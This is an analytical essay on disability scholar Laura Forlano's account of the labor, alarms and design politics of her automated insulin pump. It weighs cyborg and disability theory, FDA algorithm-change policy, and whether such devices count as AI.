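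Rebecca Monteleone, a disability scholar at the University of Toledo, is more concerned with who gets blamed. In *The Double Bind of Disability* (2025), a Disability and Progress radio interview about her book, she says that clinics hold disabled people responsible for managing their conditions but do not treat them as authorities on their own bodies. A patient can do everything right, still get a disappointing blood test result, and feel guilty.

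One of her examples is Dana Lewis, whose glucose monitor was too quiet to wake her when her blood sugar dropped at night. The manufacturer told her the volume was something to work on for the future. Lewis and her collaborators got the data off the device and built their own alarm, and later connected the readings to her insulin pump through an algorithm. Forlano, who needed fewer alarms, didn't get what she needed from the manufacturer either.

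Forlano applies the double bind to people like herself. Her essays clearly show that she was responsible, as on the night in August 2022, but they give less evidence that clinicians dismissed what she knew. In 2017 she wrote that her education had persuaded her doctor that she could manage her condition independently, and a diabetes trainer rescued her pump. The limits on her authority came mainly from the device and its manufacturer.

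Monteleone's evidence has limits too. In *Against Technoableism*, a review of Monteleone's book and one by Shew, Ione (2026) objects to the small samples and to Monteleone's deliberate exclusion of clinicians. Forlano is not a neutral judge of the book either, since University of Minnesota Press' *Medical technology and bodily authority* includes her endorsement of it.

### How much work did automation remove?

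The best evidence against Forlano's claim comes from people who built automated systems for themselves. *Device activism and material participation in healthcare* (Jansky and Langstrup, 2022) draws on 28 interviews in Germany with current and former users of open-source systems, their relatives and health professionals. The users do a great deal of upkeep. Marcel brings 3D-printed patches to a meeting to hold sensor transmitters in place. Sabrina gets an old Medtronic pump from a woman in exchange for a lift home. Others rebuild transmitters that the manufacturer designed to stop after about three months, making them rechargeable.

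People would be unlikely to go to such trouble if automation saved them nothing. Jansky and Langstrup write that the algorithm relieves users of constant decisions about doses. Ione criticizes Monteleone but accepts that the do-it-yourself system removes much of the daily mental load. One of Monteleone's interviewees wanted to "think less about staying alive". Like the Loop users, these people are not typical patients, but their experience shows that automation can reduce work that matters.

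Forlano's own essays show the same thing when the tasks are separated:

| Kind of work | What her devices took over | What remained or was added |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Routine readings, every five minutes | Fingersticks for calibration, sometimes at night |
| Calculating | Multiplication at meals; the background dose in Auto Mode | Estimating carbohydrates |
| Supplying | Pen needles and swabs | Insulin, sensors, tubing, cartridges and batteries |
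| Repairing | Very little | Finding and fixing faults in more devices |
| Managing reactions | Leaving the table to inject | Alarms in public and a device on the body |

Taken literally, Forlano's claim is false, because Auto Mode did adjust her background insulin without her. But much of this was work she had never done by hand. Before Auto Mode, her pump delivered background insulin on a preset schedule, and nobody recalculated the dose every five minutes. An algorithm can therefore do a lot of calculating and still save its user little time.

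Some of the work also moved to Forlano's phone. Putting her glucose readings there gave her one less device to carry, but it meant that a problem with the phone could become a medical problem. In March 2017, after several hours of trying to fix the phone's alarm clock, she found that the glucose app had begun to screech and crash every few minutes.

Her claim is right if "automated" means running without human labor, which is how companies often sell such products. But the essays do not establish that Auto Mode left her with more work overall, because they give no figures for how long her tasks took before and after 2018. Brantly (2023), in a US study of artificial pancreas systems, goes further and argues that seemingly liberating devices can "entangle, subjugate, and confine" their users. Monteleone's dissertation, *Account/ability*, is more cautious and finds that such technologies are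 not exclusively oppressive. Forlano's record fits Monteleone's view better, since the same pump that kept waking her also spared her the restroom stall.

### Art made from the alarms

Forlano has turned her transcribed messages into a four-and-a-half-minute spoken performance. She reads the alerts in a synthetic voice, like an enthusiastic AI agent, and switches to her own voice to comment. Her script marks the message about a lost sensor signal "super happy", and she stresses the word "required" in the request for a blood reading. Hearing the repeated orders to calibrate lets an audience feel how tiresome they are, which a monthly total cannot do. The audience does not see the labor that follows each message, such as getting up and pricking a finger.

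She has also been working with the textile artist Sasha de Koninck to turn the data into a digitally knitted blanket in blue and orange. It includes the words "Calibrate Now" and "Alert on Low", and Forlano looks forward to falling asleep under it. She says the blanket shows that human and machine labor cannot truly be separated. The way it is made supports this claim, since the pump recorded the alerts, she copied them out, and digital knitting turns them into cloth.

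The artist Itziar Barrio used the same kind of material in a series of robotic sculptures. According to Northeastern University's *Disability studies research incorporated into robotic sculpture*, Barrio programmed and inscribed some of them with Forlano's alerts and field notes. One sculpture gave the exhibition its title, "did not feel low, was sleeping", which reads like a patient's reply to a false alarm. The materials of another, *through the night* (2023), include concrete, spandex, a motor, LED lights and Forlano's alert data, according to Barrio's *A Demon that Slips into Your Telescopes while You’re Dead Tired*.

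According to Smack Mellon's *Screening and conversation with Dr. Laura Forlano*, the sculptures were shown in Brooklyn in March and April 2023 with a film by Barrio about work and the origins of the word "robot". The word comes from the Czech for forced labor. Alongside that film, the alerts look like a record of work Forlano did for a machine.

In *From Data Doubles to Data Demons*, Barrio and Forlano call the sculptures data demons and discuss data as labor, material and relations. Forlano now uses "data demons" more broadly, for ways of working with data that disrupt and confuse. Visitors to the gallery could read the words of her pump's alerts without having to act on them, as she did.

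## The disabled cyborg and Forlano's conclusions about AI

Forlano calls herself a "disabled cyborg", meaning both her body and her machines. In her 2026 article, she writes that the term reminds her that the machines are disabled too, with gaps, glitches and biases. It draws on the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who made the cyborg a political figure, and on Alison Kafer, who objected to how Haraway used disabled people.

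### From Haraway's cyborg to Forlano's

Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", in a 1960 article on space travel, as Earle recounts in *Cyborg Maintenance* (2026). They thought people would need technical augmentation to survive long trips in space. Haraway gave the word its political meaning in "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985). Her cyborg crosses the boundaries between human and animal, organism and machine, and physical and nonphysical. She wanted feminists to stop rejecting technology outright and take responsibility for how people make and use it. She also hoped they could build alliances without claiming a single shared identity.

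Haraway uses disabled people as an illustration in the manifesto, suggesting that "paraplegics and other severely handicapped people" may have the most intense experiences of merging with machines. Kafer (2013), in *Feminist, Queer, Crip*, points out that Haraway's one example is a fictional child in Anne McCaffrey's *The Ship Who Sang*, who can survive only as a brain inside a spaceship. Haraway did not examine what it is like to live with such technology. Kafer adds that a bionic hand the press called "cyborg-style" cost $18,000, and that a brace that makes walking easier can also break down the skin.

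Kafer kept the cyborg but argued that disabled people should count as cyborgs because of their political practices, not their bodies. She quotes the anthropologist Steven Kurzman, who says that wearing an artificial leg does not by itself make him a cyborg. He points instead to the leg's $11,000 cost, the job he had to get for the insurance that paid for it, and the military technology behind its materials and design.

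Forlano meets this test, since she writes about who pays for her devices, who repairs them and who decides how they work. In 2017 she also rejected the dictionary definition of a cyborg as someone whose machine parts extend their abilities beyond normal human limits. She wrote that her own devices restore abilities she used to have and "merely attempt to simulate" the work of her pancreas. This is accurate, though if anything it overstates what the pump does, because a pancreas does not need her to count carbohydrates. But Kafer also complains that news stories discuss such devices only in terms of restoring or normalizing the body. Forlano avoids that mistake by describing the work that the restoration requires.

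### Is the person or the machine at fault?

The medical model of disability locates the problem in an individual's body or mind, so the answer is to treat or correct the individual. The social model separates impairment, a physical or mental limitation, from disability, the exclusion that society adds to it. Under the social model, a wheelchair user who cannot get into a building is disabled by the building rather than by her legs, where the medical model would locate the problem.

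Kafer thinks a strict social model leaves out too much of the body. She writes that changes in architecture and attitudes will not heal diabetes. She proposes a political/relational model that allows for medical treatment, but she also asks who has access to it and what counts as normal. Even impairment is partly social on this view. How far a person must be able to walk to count as able-bodied depends on where she lives and how she earns a living.

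Forlano suggests that the problem might also be in the device. She counts technical systems among the social structures that exclude disabled people, and she wants to challenge assumptions about who or what is the "error". When a low-glucose alert wakes her and a fingerstick shows nothing wrong, the fault is in the sensor or in the threshold someone chose for it, and she should not have to think of the alert as a failure of her body.

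Forlano's need for insulin, by contrast, would remain even if every device worked perfectly and everyone around her were considerate. Her argument fits Kafer's model better than a strict social model because it holds both that her body requires treatment and that the treatment is open to criticism.

### What "disabled" adds to "faulty"

In *Living Intimately with Machines*, Forlano asks how the world might be different if people understood both themselves and their technologies to be disabled. In the line that Northeastern University quoted, she proposes to treat disability as "a property of both humans and machines". Her argument requires only that the pump have flaws that no one can permanently fix and that it depend on someone's care, not that it have a mind.

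"Faulty" would cover only some of this, because people usually repair or replace a faulty part, as Forlano did with her broken battery cap. "Disabled" suggests that failure is a lasting condition to plan for. It also applies to both the person and the machine, so the patient is no longer the only defective part of the system. The word can also be positive. Forlano told The Good Robot that disabled people use "crip" as a term of pride, for an expansion of what it means to be human. By analogy, a technical failure could be a starting point for new research methods.

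Planning for failure is sensible, and anyone who depends on a pump should have a backup. The positive meaning suits an artist better than someone trying to sleep. The analogy also has a problem. Society owes disabled people accommodation, but Forlano's complaint is that she was already accommodating the pump by getting up whenever it needed a calibration. Calling the pump disabled could make her patience look like ordinary decency and take pressure off the company that was able to improve the pump.

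A further objection is that the word belongs to a struggle over exclusion and rights. Kafer cites Rosemarie Garland-Thomson's view that dividing people into disabled and able-bodied serves to justify an unequal distribution of resources, status and power. Forlano herself reports a US State Department announcement that type 1 diabetes is among the conditions for which it could refuse someone an immigrant visa. A pump has no status or rights to lose, so it can't be excluded in this way.

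The word "property" is also a problem. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Disability and Technology?* (2023) contests the view that disability is a politically neutral property of individuals. If disability comes from the way a society treats people, then looking for it in a machine's defects brings back the medical model and applies it to the pump. Forlano's own phrase "disabled cyborg" is better because it describes the person and her devices together, and that combination can face exclusion because it includes a person. "Disabled AI" lacks that connection to a person when it describes software alone.

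### Who may use the names

In *As a cyborg, I seek a disabled reality*, the poet Jillian Weise holds that a person has to be disabled to be a cyborg, and invented the word "tryborg" for people who try to claim an identity that was never theirs. In a 2016 New York Times essay, whose text is preserved on News Sniffer, Weise called Haraway a tryborg because she is not disabled, has no interface and uses the term as a metaphor.

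Forlano easily counts as a cyborg in Weise's sense. Weise's examples include Lila Moss, who wore an insulin pump and monitor to the Met Gala. Earle builds on Weise's idea and explains why it matters who counts as a cyborg. Broken glasses and a loose wheelchair wheel may be equally annoying, but most people do not fear for their safety when they take off their glasses at night. Weise, with her prosthetic leg off, worried that she could not run from an intruder. Earle lists insulin pumps among the devices that cannot be removed, which is not quite right, because Forlano could take hers off. But she wrote in 2017 that she could not go more than an hour without being plugged in.

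Kafer worries that attaching the label "cyborg" to particular bodies makes disabled people seem like a separate kind of human, while Weise wants disabled people to control a name that others have taken from them. Forlano, who can call herself a cyborg by either standard, summarizes both criticisms of Haraway in an essay for the AI Now Institute, *Exploring the Boundaries of Humans and Machines*.

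Weise's reasoning is a bigger problem for Forlano's use of "disabled" than for her use of "cyborg." If nondisabled people should not borrow "cyborg" as a metaphor, it is not obvious that anyone should call a machine "disabled." Forlano can answer that she is disabled and is choosing the words herself. That answer covers her own use, but other people can repeat "disabled AI" without having her experience.

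Forlano's cyborg is a human who becomes more like a machine, but Chaim McNamee's essay *Embracing Ava* (Medical Health Humanities, Synapsis, April 2026) considers a machine that becomes more like a human and asks whether a conscious AI would be disabled. McNamee's example is Ava, the humanoid robot in the film *Ex Machina*, who escapes from her maker and walks into a crowd with her mechanical parts hidden. McNamee imagines her passing for human, deciding whom to tell, and looking for care from doctors who do not understand her body.

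McNamee fears that such minds would look more disabled as they improved. People would keep measuring them against humans, and their owners would control the servers they ran on and value them only for their labor. McNamee notes that people already describe AI by its deficits, for example by calling its made-up claims "hallucinations," in ways that recall how they have talked about disabled people.

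This use of "disabled" avoids the objection about exclusion, since a conscious mind in a world built for other bodies could be excluded. But it depends on such a mind existing, which McNamee says is "still an if". An insulin pump gives no evidence about whether one will exist. The two essays share a vocabulary, but Forlano's argument would hold even if no machine ever became conscious.

### Living in an algorithmic error

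In the 2026 article, Forlano shifts her focus from the nature of her machines to the effects of their failures. She takes the term "algorithmic error" from the communications scholar Mike Ananny, who wants people to distinguish the systems, causes, harms, responsibilities and remedies involved when automation fails. He also asks why some people see an error where others see a system working as intended.

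The calibration alarms are a good example. To the manufacturer, a pump that wakes its user for a fingerstick is working as programmed, but to Forlano it is ruining her sleep. Ananny's distinctions help explain how both can be right. The system was a pump relying on a sensor that needed regular correction. The immediate cause of the alarm was a rule about when to calibrate, and the harm was lost sleep, which could occur even when no part was broken. Responsibility lay largely with the company that chose the sensor and wrote the rule. One remedy was a sensor that needed no routine calibration.

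Ananny argues that errors become public problems when people cannot opt out of them, when fixing them takes collective action, and when their consequences are shared. The 670G meets these conditions unevenly. Users could opt out of Auto Mode, and about a third of adults in one review had done so within a year. But they still needed insulin, and leaving Auto Mode meant losing its help with blood sugar. The dropout figures show that many users shared the burden, and a patient could not redesign the sensor alone. This makes a good case for treating the alarms as a public problem, but the case depends on the surveys and trials as much as on Forlano's log.

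Forlano argues that such errors build up over time into a slow, everyday "microviolence", a term she learned from Anna Vallgårda. One alarm at 4 a.m. is a nuisance that a safety report listing only severe lows and ketoacidosis would leave out, but four years of broken nights are a serious harm. "Cumulative harm" would be a more helpful term, because "violence" suggests an attacker, and the same alarms were part of a system that protected her.

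Forlano next argues that designers shape the people who use their products. She calls this ontological design, following the design theorist Anne-Marie Willis. She writes that when you hate the machine, and the machine is you, "you begin to hate yourself." On the podcast, she gave the more familiar example of people changing how they speak so that Siri or Alexa will understand them.

The change in behavior is easy to believe. Forlano chews slowly while she waits for insulin to work, and she learned to look at a number before trusting how she felt. Readers also have little reason to doubt her claim about self-hatred, since she is reporting her own feelings, but it does not show that the design would affect others the same way. A user who felt safer because of the pump might come to like herself more.

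She also argues that the devices are supposed to give users knowledge but leave them uncertain. A sensor reading is a proxy for blood sugar, and the user has to act on it without knowing how far off it is. The alarm then either sounds or stays silent depending on whether this uncertain number crosses a threshold. Before she had a sensor, though, she had even less information between fingersticks. The sensor made her constantly aware of uncertainty that already existed.

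### The body as a testbed

Forlano compares life with type 1 diabetes to "test-bed urbanism", a term Orit Halpern and colleagues use in writing about cities. She argues that small software changes can rearrange a patient's daily life, and that the patient finds out how by living with them. Her example is a version of her own system that removed certain options and made pizza harder to eat.

There may have been a good reason for removing them. If one was the setting that spreads a meal dose over several hours, the algorithm would have had to adjust background insulin while a long, separate dose was still going in. A simpler system might have been safer. But the change made dinner harder for Forlano, and she doesn't describe having any say in it. The word "testbed" fits in that users discover consequences the designers did not consider or did not think important. It would be misleading if it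 suggested that Medtronic was experimenting on her, since she offers no evidence of that.

Forlano connects the power to change software with FDA policy. According to her article, the agency has tried to reduce the regulatory burden on companies by asking them to define "what" they intend an algorithm to become as it learns. She objects that this permits changes that have real effects on people's lives, and suggests asking "who" future users want to become.

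Her account is correct but covers only half of the policy. The wording comes from a discussion paper the FDA published in 2019, which paired the "what" with a "how", the methods a company would use to control risks as the algorithm changed. The agency developed the idea into guidance on predetermined change control plans, which it finalized in December 2024. The plan must describe the changes the company intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one, but a change outside the plan may need its own review.

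Forlano is right that this policy reduces the burden on companies and lets a device change after people have started to depend on it, but she leaves out the review that comes first. She does identify a gap with her "who" question, because a company could show that an update dosed insulin safely without asking whether users would miss the option it removed. The pizza example is not evidence against the policy, because nothing in her account links the lost options to a plan of this kind, and the FDA first approved the 670G in 2016, before it had proposed such plans.

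### Design led by the people affected

Forlano wants the people most affected by AI, and most likely to be harmed by it, to lead its development, a principle she attributes to the disability justice group Sins Invalid. She also wants designers to consider every project from the perspective of disabled people, and to ask what humans want to become with technology before asking what companies want AI to become. She recommends critical data studies to designers and offers eleven coined words containing "AI", such as "LAIbor", "ContextuAI" and "BiAIsed". Designers can use these words as a checklist of things to look at, but not to decide what to do when two of them conflict.

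Forlano is cautious about how much participation can achieve. In 2020 she co-wrote *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* with Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and Olaitan Awomolo. The paper warns against "participation-washing", in which an organization involves people in ways that make a system look fair but give them little power over it. It also points out that many people already participate in machine learning as workers, for instance by labeling data, often without pay or recognition.

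A pump company could make the same mistake by inviting patients to a workshop, hearing that the alarms keep them awake, and releasing the next version with the alarms unchanged. For participation to matter, patients would need some power over the decision, such as the right to delay a release or to keep an option the company wanted to drop.

Users also want different things. Forlano needed fewer alarms at night, while Dana Lewis built her own alarm because the manufacturer's was too quiet to wake her. A panel that included both could not have settled on one correct volume, but it might have persuaded the company to let people choose, within limits that ensured an audible alarm for the most dangerous lows. Whoever set those limits would have to weigh patients' experience against clinical evidence about what happens when someone misses an alarm.

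### Is an insulin pump AI?

Forlano calls her pump an AI system and describes such medical devices as "canaries in the coal mine" for the values that designers build into technology. The 670G sets background insulin with a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a type long used in industrial control. The controller adjusts to the user's recent insulin needs, but its designers chose the form of the calculation in advance. It did not learn to dose from a large collection of examples, the way a language model learns to write.

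The 670G pump counts as AI if the term means any software that turns data into decisions without asking a person each time. Most people now use the term for systems trained on data, and by that definition the pump is ordinary automatic control. Forlano's use of the broad meaning is defensible, but she generalizes from her pump to "all AI systems" without saying that the two may work very differently.

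Some of her conclusions depend on calling the system AI. The FDA's policy on algorithms that learn has little relevance to a controller whose basic rule is fixed. Her claim that all AI systems require human labor may well be true, but evidence from a pump cannot establish it for systems she did not study. Nor can that evidence establish that AI shapes people who never use it, as she suggests. Her pump shaped her because it was attached to her and she could not safely ignore it.

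Other conclusions hold for any system that acts on a person's behalf, whatever it is called. All of them would apply to a pump controlled by a trained model, and many would apply to a thermostat. The system's decisions can be no better than the information it gets, so someone has to check the sensor. A fixed threshold will sometimes interrupt people for no reason. An update can remove an option that a user relied on, and small demands on her attention can add up. When the system breaks, she needs another way to perform its function, and often another person to help.

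The simplicity of the 670G makes one of these problems easier to study. When it required a blood reading on July 1, 2019, the message included the rule it had applied, and the possible causes were low blood sugar or a bad sensor. It can be much harder to find out why a large trained model produced a particular output, so separating causes from responsibilities, as Ananny recommends, would take more work than it does with Forlano's log.

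Canaries were useful to miners because they breathed the same air and reacted sooner. Forlano's comparison holds for hazards that other people share, such as a product that keeps interrupting them or changes without their consent, but not for those that come from her dependence on insulin, since most people can switch off a chatbot without becoming ill. Regulation is another difference, and it strengthens her warning. The 670G went through the FDA's strictest review for devices, yet the main results of its pivotal trial did not include sleep. Companies that release software without such a review have even less reason to study how it affects people's sleep.
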